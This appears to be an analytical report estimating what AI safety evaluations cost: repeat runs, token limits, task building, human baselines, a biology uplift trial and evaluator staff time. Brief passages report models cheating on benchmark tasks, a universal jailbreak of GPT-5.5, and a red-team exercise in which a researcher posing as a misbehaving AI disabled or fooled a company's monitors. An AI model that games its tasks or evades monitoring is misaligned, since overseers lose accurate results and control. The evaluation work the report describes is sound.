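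An agent can fail a task and then succeed on the next attempt, so evaluators repeat runs to measure how often it succeeds. The bill grows in proportion to the number of runs. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* estimates that eight runs instead of one would raise the cost of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard from $40,000 to about $320,000, or about $36,000 for each of its nine models. Some researchers go without repeat runs. *A Matter of TASTE* (2026), a paper on making agent benchmarks harder, explains that API costs ruled them out.

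The statistical benefit depends on what the evaluator wants to know. Suppose a model succeeds in half its runs on a suite of 71 tasks. If all the tasks are equally hard for it, the standard error of the score is √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ number of runs):

- One run per task: √(0.25 ÷ 71) = 5.9 percentage points
- Five runs per task: √(0.25 ÷ 355) = 2.7 percentage points

A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors each way, so five runs shrink it from about ±12 points to about ±5.

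Real tasks are not equally hard, and repeats cannot correct for an unrepresentative choice of tasks. If differences in difficulty account for half of the variance, the calculation becomes:

- One run per task: √((0.125 + 0.125) ÷ 71) = 5.9 points
- Five runs per task: √((0.125 + 0.125 ÷ 5) ÷ 71) = 4.6 points
- Unlimited runs per task: √(0.125 ÷ 71) = 4.2 points

In this case, running each task five times instead of once multiplies spending by five for a modest gain, and further repeats add very little. More tasks would help if they are different enough. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) found that on benchmarks with groups of related questions, the true standard error can be more than three times the naive estimate, which treats the questions as independent.

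High token limits and repeated runs tend to leave less money for a wide range of tasks. *When Agents Slow Down* used only 14 problems because of its computing budget. With four agents, five sessions per problem and 100 million tokens per session, even 14 problems take 28 billion tokens, which cost roughly $28,000 at $1 per million.

An evaluator looking for a dangerous ability may care less about the average than about whether the model can do a particular task at all. Repeats matter much more here. If the model's true chance of success is 10%, the chance of seeing at least one success is 1 − 0.9^runs:

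- One run: 10%
- Five runs: 41%
- Ten runs: 65%
- 29 runs: 95%

At AISI's average of $10 per run, running one task 29 times costs $290. Doing that for all 71 tasks would cost about $20,600, so it makes sense to save the extra runs for tasks where the answer would change the assessment.

Repeats also show how consistent a model is. The Hugging Face article cites an agent benchmark on which performance fell from 60% on a single run to 25% when the agent had to succeed in all eight. If the agent had a 60% chance on every task, it would pass all eight runs only 1.7% of the time (0.6^8). Its success rate must therefore have varied widely between tasks, and it must have solved some of them almost every time. One run per task cannot reveal this. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) similarly describes three different patterns of failure during a task that all produce the same time-horizon curve.

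An evaluator of new agents will usually have to pay for both long runs and repeats of them, because splitting one long run into several short ones can lower the newest models' scores. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long run with ten runs of a tenth the length. On Humanity's Last Exam, the ten short runs produced at least one correct answer on 61% of questions, compared with 42% for the long run. On FrontierMath, they raised the average only from 62.5% to 65.3%, and the three newest models, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6, did worse than with one long run.

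### FrontierMath Erdős, with and without the limit

*FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom and published by Epoch AI, describes a benchmark of 68 conjectures that were all unsolved in August 2026. Most were posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, and the agent has to prove or disprove each one in Lean. It gets one attempt per conjecture, with limits of $300 and 72 hours, so a pass through the benchmark should cost at most 68 × $300 = $20,400.

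Epoch AI tested five models. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the conjectures within the limit, and the other four models solved none.

In Astra's case the limit didn't work as intended. OpenAI had not yet published the model's prices, so Epoch AI's software used those of GPT-5.6 Sol, which were about half as high. Attempts that appeared to stop at $300 had really cost $545 to $572. Astra also disproved a third conjecture, at a cost of $405, which Epoch AI did not count towards the score. If all the other attempts ran to the limit, the real bill was well over $20,400:

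- 65 unsolved conjectures × $545 to $572 = $35,400 to $37,200
- Three solved conjectures: $218 + $247 + $405 = $870
- Total: about $36,000 to $38,000

Epoch AI's $20,000 figure for this run is close to what the run would have cost if the limit had held. Any evaluator testing a model before release can run into the same problem. Setting the limit in tokens avoids it, but the evaluator then has to guess what the tokens will cost.

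Epoch AI went on to make more attempts with Astra, some with larger budgets and different agent setups. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) puts the computing for all attempts at more than $220,000. In total, Astra solved five conjectures. The cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of problems solved, looks like this:

- With the $300 limit: about $20,000 ÷ 2 = $10,000
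- All attempts: $220,000 ÷ 5 = $44,000

The later attempts were even less productive than the second figure suggests. The first run found three of the five solutions and actually cost about $37,000. Later runs cost about $183,000 and found only two more, or about $90,000 each. Epoch AI tried 56 of the unsolved conjectures two to five times each, and all 172 attempts failed.

But Astra could solve those two problems, which the original run had missed. It solved each in one of three attempts, for $363 and $617, so a $300 limit would have stopped both successful runs. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), people and AI systems had together solved 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October, many of them in a release of over 700 proofs by OpenAI. A score of 3% at $300 per problem was therefore a poor guide to what a developer with more computing power, and perhaps a better model, could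 do two months later.

### Ways to spend less

One saving is free. An evaluator that wants scores at several limits can run each task once at the highest limit and work out afterwards which runs would have succeeded at the lower ones. *Beyond Success Rate* uses this method, which also makes for a fairer comparison than separate runs. (It isn't perfect if the agent can see its remaining budget, since it may pace itself differently.)

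Cutting the number of tasks saves the most on question sets. The Hugging Face article reports the 100- to 200-fold reduction for HELM and another project that replaced a test of 14,000 questions with 100, losing about 2% in accuracy. For agents, *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* recommends keeping only tasks that were solved in 30% to 70% of past attempts. This removes 44% to 70% of the tasks and cuts the cost by a factor of about 1.8 to 3.3, close to the factor of 2 to 3.5 in the previous section. The Hugging Face article reports no general method for benchmarks in which agents train models.

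The agent method ranks models correctly but predicts their scores poorly when the scaffold changes. It also drops every task that fewer than 30% of past attempts solved, so it suits a leaderboard much better than a safety test, which needs the hardest tasks.

Stopping hopeless runs early looks more promising. McFadyen and colleagues used a second model to detect when an agent had submitted the same answer three times in a row, and then ended the run. When the agents got no feedback on their answers, this rule ended 92% to 100% of runs on FrontierMath, SWE-Bench Pro and HealthBench before the tokens ran out. On TerminalBench it ended about 66%, and the rest used their full 10 million tokens. But the second model may be stricter on some benchmarks than on others, and it could stop an agent that was about to try something new.

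AISI and Irregular suggest using cost per success to choose a token limit. At a very low limit there are few successes, so each is expensive. As the limit rises, the cost per success falls, then rises again as more of the money goes to runs that will never succeed. The limit with the lowest cost per success is a sensible choice for someone who wants to know what a task costs to automate. A safety evaluator should probably set a higher one, because a rare success on a hard task may matter more than ten cheap ones.

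The largest saving would come from using cheap runs to predict the results of expensive ones. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time at 2 million tokens and might reach 30% at 50 million, a rise of about 5.4 percentage points each time the limit doubles. If success rates always rose this steadily, an evaluator could stop at 8 million tokens, where the model would succeed about 16% of the time, and extrapolate. But Model E's results barely changed when its limit doubled, and nobody can tell from cheap runs alone when a model's results will level off. AISI is still developing forecasting methods and "minimum informative budgets", which would mark the point where a higher limit no longer lets a model solve harder tasks.

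### A bill for one cyber suite

The 71 cyber tasks that McFadyen and colleagues describe are a reasonable basis for an estimate. Running each task five times takes 355 runs, each limited to 50 million tokens. AISI's average of $10 comes from earlier runs on part of its private tests, so applying it to the whole suite is an assumption. The rows for an expensive model assume it costs five times as much per token and uses the same number of tokens.

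| Case | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Five runs per task at the average cost | 355 × $10 | $3,550 |
| Ten runs per task | 710 × $10 | $7,100 |
| Five runs, expensive model | 355 × $50 | $17,750 |
| Five runs, all at AISI's highest cost | 355 × $60 | $21,300 |
| Ten runs, expensive model | 710 × $50 | $35,500 |

The $21,300 is close to the maximum for a model at ordinary prices, because it assumes every run uses the full 50 million tokens at $1.20 per million. Doubling the limit to 100 million tokens would at most double the $3,550, and would probably add much less, since many runs would finish before reaching 50 million.

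Adding five runs of The Last Ones, a simulated network, at 100 million tokens each would cost about $400 with Opus 4.6 and about $2,000 with a model five times as expensive. This would bring the bill for the suite and the simulated network to about $4,000, or about $20,000 with the more expensive model. Neither figure includes staff time, the machines that host the simulated networks, or repeats of runs that fail for technical reasons.

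Limiting the suite to tasks of medium difficulty would save perhaps $2,500 at the basic price, too little to justify dropping the hardest tasks. The same cut could save over $12,000 with the expensive model, but an evaluator short of money would do better to start with two or three runs per task and add more only where results are mixed or the task is especially important.

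## What it costs to build tests and measure human performance

Before an evaluator can run a test, someone has to write the tasks, build a software environment for each one, write a grader and check that a person can solve the task. For many tests, the evaluator also pays experts to attempt the tasks so that it can compare the model with people. METR (2026) estimates that one biology benchmark, the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), cost $400,000 and that another, LAB-Bench, cost $2.9 million. Even the VCT cost nearly 30 times the $14,000 it takes to run an average model through AutoformBench.

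An evaluator can use the same test on many models, so the cost per model depends on how long the test stays useful. Some well-known benchmarks stayed useful for less than two years.

### Writing and checking tasks

METR used to pay outsiders to write tasks for agents. METR's *Specification* suggests that task writers describe the files and outside resources the agent can use, the prompt, the steps of a solution, the time and money a person would need, and the scoring method. METR's *Introduction* to the programme lists a reward of $300 for each hour a professional would need, so an eight-hour task earned $2,400. METR paid out more than $100,000, enough for about 330 hours' worth of tasks at that rate, and stopped accepting submissions in November 2024.

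The $300 understates the full cost, because METR's staff still had to test and repair what they bought. METR researcher David Rein said in a September 2025 podcast interview, AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, that creating tasks was the most expensive and difficult part of measuring time horizons. Evaluators can instead look for suitable tasks in real work, but they then have to adapt them to run in their own software.

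Checking is a separate job. *APEX-Agents* (2026) describes a benchmark of professional work that 256 experts, including former consultants, bankers and corporate lawyers, helped to build. Experts who had not seen a task before did 96 of the tasks from scratch, a fifth of the total, and this turned up minor problems in 10% of them. The average task took 1.37 hours. At $100 an hour, which is an assumption and probably low for a corporate lawyer, the check would have cost:

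- A fifth of the tasks: 96 × 1.37 hours × $100 = about $13,000
- All the tasks: 480 × 1.37 hours × $100 = about $66,000

For cyber tests, the environment can be harder to build than the task. Ghanem (2025), in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, explains that AISI began with "capture the flag" challenges, in which the agent breaks into a server to find a hidden string of text. These are easy to grade because the software only has to check whether the agent found the string. Public challenges also come with a free human baseline, since many people have competed in them, but competitors post their solutions online. AISI commissioned its own challenges before adapting any public ones, because it expected to know better than the competitions' organisers which risks it wanted to model. It had to collect the human baselines for the commissioned challenges itself.

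AISI then started using "cyber ranges", simulated networks with several operating systems, internal barriers and monitoring to detect intruders. It runs them as virtual machines on powerful dedicated servers, and the grader has to check for real effects, such as whether the agent got the data out. Ghanem gives no prices, but he says few people build such ranges because those with the skills are busy defending real networks.

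Harder cyber tests can be expensive to build because they may require unpublished software vulnerabilities. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, describes a request for a "hard mode" version of a popular benchmark, in which models would have to exploit serious vulnerabilities that nobody has published. Canal said that one can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and that he would be bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. At those prices, ten would cost $500,000 to $1 million before anyone built a test environment, and each would lose much of its value as a test if someone else published it. One AI company told Canal that its model could search the open internet for new vulnerabilities instead, which would save the money but could put other people's systems at risk.

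### Paying experts for a human baseline

METR needs human baselines because a time horizon is a length of human working time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) uses more than 800 human attempts, totalling 2,529 hours. Its 170 tasks include 66 that take seconds, the seven RE-Bench tasks, and 97 software tasks, nearly all from METR's HCAST suite, which has 189 tasks in all according to *Think Fast* (2026). Almost all the hours come from 558 attempts at HCAST and RE-Bench, of which 286 succeeded, because the other tasks are so short. METR's employees did those short tasks themselves.

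METR's *Contractor Software Engineers*, a recruitment notice apparently from late 2024, offered $100 an hour for this work. People who completed a task also got $50 for each hour that it took on average, and the fastest of them got another $100 per average hour. If METR had paid these rates throughout, and if every attempt had lasted the average time, the baselines would have cost:

- Base pay: 2,529 hours × $100 = $252,900
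- Average attempt: 2,529 hours ÷ 558 = 4.5 hours
- Bonuses for success: 286 × 4.5 hours × $50 = about $64,000
- Bonuses for the best attempt: 82 tasks × 4.5 hours × $100 = about $37,000
- Total: about $354,000, or $140 per hour

That is about $1,240 per successful attempt. The real total was probably lower, because METR had recently raised its pay, according to the notice. The figure leaves out the cost of the paid trial tasks METR used to choose people and of the staff who reviewed screen recordings to catch cheating.

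The seven RE-Bench tasks account for a modest part of this. METR collected 71 expert attempts, with a limit of eight hours each:

- RE-Bench: 71 × 8 hours × $100 = $56,800
- HCAST: (2,529 − 568) hours × $100 = $196,100

Rein guessed that the HCAST baselines cost at least tens of thousands of dollars and possibly low hundreds of thousands, though he admitted he should have known the number more accurately. The $196,100 figure is consistent with the top of that range.

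An evaluator that hires people who are slow at the work will overestimate how long its tasks take, and therefore the model's time horizon. In a test by Kwa and colleagues on some of METR's own software problems, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. The pay scheme can also distort the data. METR's bonuses gave people a reason to abandon a hard task early for one where they expected to earn more.

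Baselines get expensive quickly as tasks get longer, and people often fail the longer ones more than half the time. Suppose an evaluator wants two successful attempts at each task and half of all attempts succeed, so that it needs four on average. At $140 an hour, one task costs:

- Eight-hour task: 4 × 8 × $140 = about $4,500
- Week-long task (40 hours): 4 × 40 × $140 = about $22,000
- Month-long task (167 hours): 4 × 167 × $140 = about $94,000

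METR has mostly avoided this expense. Its newer suite, Time Horizon 1.1, has 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, but METR (2026) measured human times for only five of them and estimated the rest. Measuring the other 26 would cost at least $116,000 on the assumptions above, and more if many take much longer than eight hours.

Estimating how long tasks take people costs less than measuring it, but the estimates can be wrong. In *APEX-Agents*, experts expected a sample of tasks to take 1.70 hours on average, 24% more than the 1.37 hours they actually took. (The paper gives 33%, apparently because it compares the sample's actual time with the estimate for the whole benchmark.) An error of that size is small compared with METR's wide confidence intervals, but nobody has checked whether people can estimate a week-long task as accurately as one that takes an hour and a half.

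### The 153-person laboratory trial

Some dangers depend on what people can do with a model's help, and the most direct way to measure that is an experiment with people. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and gave them five tasks that together model the steps for making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Everyone could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half could also use the latest models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off.

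The trial ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025, with 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. Participants had to work out the procedures and choose the materials on their own. The scientists who assessed their samples did not know which group had produced them. In the group with AI, 5.2% of participants completed all three core tasks, compared with 6.6% in the group without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

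METR puts the cost at $1.9 million and says that the trial took the full attention of a team of four for more than a year. Hong and colleagues say that participants received hourly pay and a bonus, but not how much. At an assumed $20 an hour, the costs look like this:

- Per participant: $1.9 million ÷ 153 = about $12,400
- Hours worked: 153 people × 37 sessions attended on average × 4 hours = about 22,600
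- Pay: 22,600 hours × $20 = about $450,000, or a quarter of the total

So most of the money probably went on staff, the laboratory and materials. METR says that most of the costs are fixed and that adding another model for participants to use is straightforward. That is true if the evaluator wants to know how much current models help as a group. People in this trial could switch between models, so the trial could not measure how much any one model helped. Measuring each model separately would require a different group of people for each one.

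The groups would also have to be larger. Hong and colleagues planned for about 75 people per group because they expected 19% of people to succeed without AI and 40% with it. Success was much rarer, so even a doubling would have been hard to detect. If AI raised the success rate from 6% to 12%, the standard formula for an 80% chance of finding the difference (at the usual 5% significance level) gives:

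- People per group: 7.84 × (0.06 × 0.94 + 0.12 × 0.88) ÷ 0.06² = about 350
- Total for one model and a comparison group: about 700

That is more than four times as many people as the trial had. Giving participants more time, or counting the steps they complete as well as final successes, might reduce the number needed.

Time is a bigger obstacle than money. A company usually has days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. METR counts four new frontier models that came out while the trial was running, including GPT-5, which participants received partway through, in August. By the time Hong and colleagues published their results in February 2026, the models were at least six months old. At the same price, running a trial for each of ten models a year would cost $19 million, and every result would arrive too late to inform the model's release.

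METR's alternative is to run perhaps two trials a year, at a cost of about $3.8 million a year, and use them to check the benchmarks that evaluators run on every model. This approach makes sense only if a company can tighten the safeguards on a model found to be dangerous, which it can't do after publishing the model's files for anyone to download.

Studies on a computer are easier to arrange than laboratory trials, but they measure performance on different tasks. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, novices spent up to 13 hours on the most involved problems. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* reports 156 hours for each participant in the laboratory trial. The computer study found that AI helped novices substantially, but an agency that paid only for this cheaper study could not tell whether the help would carry over to laboratory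 work.

### Why tests wear out

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026), a study of 60 benchmarks, defines a saturated benchmark as one that no longer reliably separates the best models from each other. This can happen quickly. Epoch AI launched FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, in July 2025 and declared it saturated about 14 months later, in September 2026.

A safety test can lose its main use while it can still rank models. Companies used to argue that a model was unlikely to help much with biological weapons because it scored below human experts on biology benchmarks. That argument fails once the model beats the experts. METR says models seem to beat most benchmarks within months.

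METR has the same problem with its own suite. Time Horizon 1.1 has 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, up from 14 in the first version, but only five of its 228 tasks take 16 hours or longer. With so few tasks at that length, one unexpected success or failure can change the estimate a lot, which helps explain why the interval for GPT-5.6 Sol ran from 5 to 40 hours.

Replacing the easy tasks with hard ones gets more difficult as models improve. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) points out that many people can write questions of low or medium difficulty. But a question that the best models will still fail needs an author close to the limit of human ability in the field and an answer that others can verify. Each new version of a test is therefore likely to cost more than the last.

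Tests also become contaminated when models see their problems or solutions in training. OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, in August 2024 and stopped using it 18 months later, in February 2026. It explained in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) that the test was increasingly contaminated. METR tries to prevent this by keeping most of its tasks private, and it told outside authors not to post about their tasks or discuss them with AI assistants that might train on the conversation. However, outsiders can't look for mistakes in a private test.

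Tests often contain many mistakes. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as the replacement, then audited it. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks were broken. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* traces the defects to the real software projects that supplied the tasks, which left some tasks too strict, too vague or misleading. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the test because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

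If every broken task rejected correct work, a perfect model would score only about 70%. This may be another reason McFadyen and colleagues found that extra tokens barely raised scores on SWE-Bench Pro, since using more tokens doesn't help a model pass a task with a faulty grader.

Careful evaluators also have to fix their tests. In the ten months after publishing its first suite of 170 tasks, METR removed 15 tasks and updated 53. If all 68 were original tasks, that is 40% of the suite. Some tasks had confusing descriptions, some had errors in their graders, and some were easy for a model to pass by cheating. METR also changed its estimate of how long people take on 26 of the updated tasks.

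### Fixed cost per model

The construction cost of a test becomes a cost per model once the planner assumes how long the test will last:

**fixed cost per model = construction cost ÷ (useful life in years × models tested per year)**

An agency interested in automated AI research might want 40 new tasks with an average length of 16 hours. Using METR's old bounty for writing and four human attempts per task:

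- Writing: 40 tasks × 16 hours × $300 = $192,000
- Baselines: 40 tasks × 4 attempts × 16 hours × $140 = about $358,000
- Total: $550,000

This estimate is low because it leaves out the cost of the agency's own staff, who would have to check and repair the tasks. The table compares the suite with the two biology benchmarks for an agency that tests ten models a year. The lifetimes are examples, since nobody has published how long these tests stay useful.

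| Useful life | VCT, $400,000 | New long-task suite, $550,000 | LAB-Bench, $2.9 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $13,000 | $18,000 | $97,000 |
| 18 months, as for SWE-bench Verified | $27,000 | $37,000 | $193,000 |
| 14 months, as for FrontierMath Tier 4 | $34,000 | $47,000 | $249,000 |
| 6 months | $80,000 | $110,000 | $580,000 |

Cutting the useful life from three years to six months multiplies the cost per model by six. The same formula gives $380,000 per model for METR's proposal to run a laboratory trial every six months, although each trial would cover several models together.

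An evaluator will usually repair a suite and add to it, as METR did, instead of replacing it all at once, so it is simpler to budget by the year. A $550,000 suite that lasts 14 months costs about $470,000 a year to keep current if the replacements cost no more than the originals.

If two agencies each test ten models a year, sharing the suite would halve each agency's cost per model, from $47,000 to about $24,000. But more people would then have copies of the tasks and could leak them. If a leak made the suite unusable after six months, each agency would pay $55,000 per model, more than the $47,000 it would have paid for its own suite that lasted 14 months.

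## Staff time, access to models and secure facilities

An evaluator with a working test suite still has to pay people to run it, interpret the results and agree with the developer on what to publish. This staff time probably costs $80,000 to $400,000 per pre-release assessment, compared with about $4,000 to $20,000 for the tokens in the cyber suite priced earlier. The staff estimate is much less reliable than the token estimate because evaluators have published few figures on how many people worked on an assessment and for how long.

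### Published durations and team sizes

Some published figures describe the access window, the period in which the evaluator can use the model. METR had ten business days with Claude Opus 5.5, for example, but its staff also had to prepare beforehand and write up the results. METR did not give the access dates or staff hours for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Other figures cover only part of the work. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that AISI found a "universal jailbreak", a general way around a model's safeguards, in OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with six hours of expert effort. Those six hours exclude AISI's separate tests of the model's cyber abilities, and probably the years the experts spent learning to break safeguards.

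More detail is available on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which looked at how much AI speeds up the company's own research. The investigation took 11 weeks, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* It included about 15 interviews and produced a full report of about 100 pages, according to METR's description, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that the process began "earlier in the year", in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), so some of the preparation may not be counted in the 11 weeks.

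Headcounts vary just as much. Jurkovic and colleagues list three contributors to their review of one section of an Anthropic risk report. Reuters reports that the METR team with employee-level access at Anthropic had six members. In a separate project, one METR researcher spent some weeks inside Anthropic, acting as a misbehaving AI model to test whether the company's monitoring would catch it. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort.

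Of the figures below, only the one for the laboratory trial includes both team size and duration for the whole job.

| Work | Published figure | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 evaluation | 10 business days | Access to the model |
| GPT-5.5 safeguards | 6 hours | Expert effort to find one jailbreak |
| Four-company pilot | 28 days | Assessment window |
| AI research at Anthropic | 11 weeks | Length of the investigation |
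| Review of one risk report section | 3 people | Named contributors |
| Embedded team at Anthropic | 6 people | Headcount |
| Laboratory trial in biology | 4 people, more than a year | Full attention of the team |

### METR's pilot with four companies

Much of the work on an evaluation can fall outside its window. The window for METR's pilot assessment of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI ran from 16 February to 16 March 2026, and METR's *Featured Research* dates the published report to 19 May, 64 days after the window closed. The whole exercise therefore took at least 92 days, or about 13 weeks.

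Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and their raw chains of thought. The companies also shared non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast progress was going. METR ran its own tests, including benchmarks and open-ended challenges such as hacking METR's own infrastructure. It also studied incidents that the companies had reported to it privately.

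METR then wrote a private report for each company. The companies decided which non-public information METR could disclose, and METR used the approved information to write the public report. METR therefore had to write five reports and negotiate disclosures with four companies. It sent the companies a draft of the public report a week before the planned publication date. METR made minor edits in response to their comments, but the companies had no right to approve the report.

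Any company could have left the pilot silently before approving the use of its information. METR gives this as one reason the pilot did not provide robust accountability. It was also a financial risk, because a company that withdrew in April would have left METR with weeks of work it could not publish.

The executive summary does not give the staff hours for any of this work. Some of the time went on working out the process, which METR says had "no established template", so a repeat might be quicker. METR tentatively planned a repeat for late 2026.

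Negotiating disclosure can take effort even when the evaluator has agreed to the terms in advance. In the later assessment of Anthropic's research, the company could redact any non-public information, and METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and METR added a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing the information they protected. An agency with a legal right to publish might avoid some of this work, but it would still have to keep trade secrets and dangerous details out of its reports.

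### Reading transcripts

Staff probably spend much of their time before publication reading transcripts, the records of what an agent did during its runs. A score alone does not show whether the agent failed because the task was too hard or because the task was broken, or whether it succeeded by cheating.

When METR evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it manually reviewed many failed runs by an earlier version of the model. Some runs had failed because the instructions were ambiguous or the task assumed tools the agent did not have. METR found seven problematic tasks, and leaving them out raised the time horizon from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 28 minutes. It noted that reviewing only failures is biased, because it can only raise the score. An unbiased check would require reading the successful runs too.

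Cheating is harder to deal with. METR used an AI monitor to look for it and manually re-scored clear cases as failures. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, counting those runs as successes would have raised the time horizon by about 40%, to 3 hours 50 minutes, which would not have changed METR's conclusions. Seven months later, counting such runs as successes raised GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon from 11.3 hours to over 270.

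Discarding the cheating runs gave a figure of 71 hours, but it did not solve the problem either, because it left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most for measuring such a capable model. METR thinks the scaffold's prompts and the exact wording of the task instructions can also affect how often a model cheats, so an evaluator might want to rewrite the instructions and rerun the tasks, which takes staff time and tokens.

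A rough calculation shows why nobody reads everything. The hypothetical agent run in the first section left a record of 100,000 tokens, or about 75,000 words. At 250 words a minute, one person would need five hours to read it. METR's Time Horizon 1.1 suite has 228 tasks, so for one run of each:

- One person: 228 × 5 hours = 1,140 hours, or more than 28 weeks
- An AI reader: 228 × 100,000 tokens at $4 per million = about $91, plus the cost of its comments

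The total for human readers is too high because many of the tasks are short and people can skim. But the calculation also assumes only one run per task, and records of difficult runs can be much longer. Using AI for the first reading costs so little that the main expense is the time people spend checking the runs it flags. If it flagged a tenth of them, a person would need about 115 hours, or nearly three working weeks, to read those in full.

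An evaluator can save time by accepting the developer's word. For example, OpenAI assured METR that it had not artificially suppressed relevant capabilities in GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and had shared any technique known to improve the model's performance drastically. METR assumed these statements were true without verifying them. That is reasonable for a voluntary exercise, but a regulator may not be able to rely on such assurances, and verifying them would require much deeper access.

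Time also limits how carefully an evaluator can test its own methods. METR checked whether GPT-5.1-Codex-Max would do better with OpenAI's scaffold than with METR's. It found no sign of this, but infrastructure problems kept it from running the scaffolds on the same set of tasks, and it could not complete a perfect comparison during the assessment.

### From person-weeks to money

Pay varies widely between employers, so this estimate uses a low and a high rate. The low rate assumes a salary of $120,000, for a public body that pays modestly. The high rate assumes $300,000, for an evaluator that competes with AI companies for staff. Both add 50% for overheads such as pensions, management and office space, and assume 45 working weeks a year. The salaries are assumptions, not published pay bands, and a planner should replace them with the agency's own figures.

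- Low: $120,000 × 1.5 ÷ 45 = $4,000 per person-week
- High: $300,000 × 1.5 ÷ 45 = $10,000 per person-week

The laboratory trial offers a partial check on these rates. Four people working for a year is 180 person-weeks, which would cost $720,000 to $1.8 million. The trial cost $1.9 million in total, of which about $450,000 probably went to participants' pay. If all the rest went to the team, the team cost about $8,000 per person-week, and less if that money also covered the laboratory and materials. The high rate of $10,000 may therefore be too high for some kinds of staff.

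An estimate for a pre-release assessment also requires an assumption about how long the work takes. The pilot took 13 weeks, which was 3.3 times as long as its access window. If an assessment with two weeks of access also takes 3.3 times as long as its access window, it takes 6.6 weeks. A team of three to six people is plausible, based on published team sizes for other kinds of work. The table assumes that everyone works full time.

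| Work | Person-weeks | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Review of one section of a risk report: 3 people, 1 to 2 weeks each | 3 to 6 | $12,000 to $60,000 |
| Pre-release assessment: 3 to 6 people, 6.6 weeks | 20 to 40 | $80,000 to $400,000 |
| Investigation of one company: 3 to 6 people, 11 weeks | 33 to 66 | $132,000 to $660,000 |
| Embedded team: 6 people, one year | 270 | $1.1 million to $2.7 million |

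The first and last rows use published headcounts for those kinds of work, but six people may be too few for an embedded team. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs argues that a team this small will spend most of its capacity keeping up with Anthropic's internal documents. He notes that large banks, which Anthropic used as a comparison, have whole teams of resident examiners. Krell works for a security vendor, but the comparison is fair.

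Embedded staff may also be hard to share between projects. Even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects have no access to the embedded team's work, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. An agency that wanted a full-time team of six at each of four companies would need 24 people, who would cost $4.3 million to $10.8 million a year.

A new agency will probably be slower than METR at first. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* used some non-public evidence that Anthropic had already shared with METR during other collaborations. An agency without that history would have to ask for the evidence and learn how to interpret it.

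### What donated tokens and access are worth

METR's accounts leave out the value of the tokens that developers give it. According to *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, METR uses these tokens for research and engineering as well as evaluations, so an agency that only wanted evaluations would need to buy fewer tokens than METR uses.

The GPT-5.1-Codex-Max evaluation is a reasonable basis for pricing them. METR gave the model 170 tasks with a budget of 32 million tokens per attempt, the highest it had ever used. The budget was so high partly because OpenAI's interface made METR's scaffold use more tokens for each action. One attempt at every task could use at most 170 × 32 million = 5.44 billion tokens. At three of the rates from earlier sections, these would cost:

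- $0.55 per million, as in the hypothetical Opus 5.5 run: about $3,000
- $1.20 per million, AISI's most expensive run: about $6,500
- $4 per million, Bowley's figure for Mythos Preview: about $22,000

The real number was probably much lower. Many tasks take a person only seconds, and METR saw only a modest benefit beyond 5 million tokens per attempt. If METR made five attempts at each task and the average attempt used 5 million tokens, the total would be 4.25 billion tokens, which would cost about $2,300 to $17,000. If all five attempts at every task used the full token budget, the cost would still be no more than $109,000 at the highest rate.

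So for a suite like METR's, donated tokens are probably worth less than the evaluator's staff time, and they may be worth less than the developer's staff time too. For the 11-week assessment, thezvi quotes METR as saying that two Anthropic researchers met with the team frequently and spent substantial time collecting and analysing data. If each gave half their time, that was 11 person-weeks, or $44,000 to $110,000 at the rates above, and Anthropic may well pay more than those rates assume. Anthropic also provides the embedded team's office space and hardware.

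Other kinds of access, such as to GPT-5.6 Sol's raw chain of thought or the unreleased models in METR's pilot, have no list price. An agency can't get this access by buying more tokens, so it needs the developer's agreement or a law that requires the developer to provide it.

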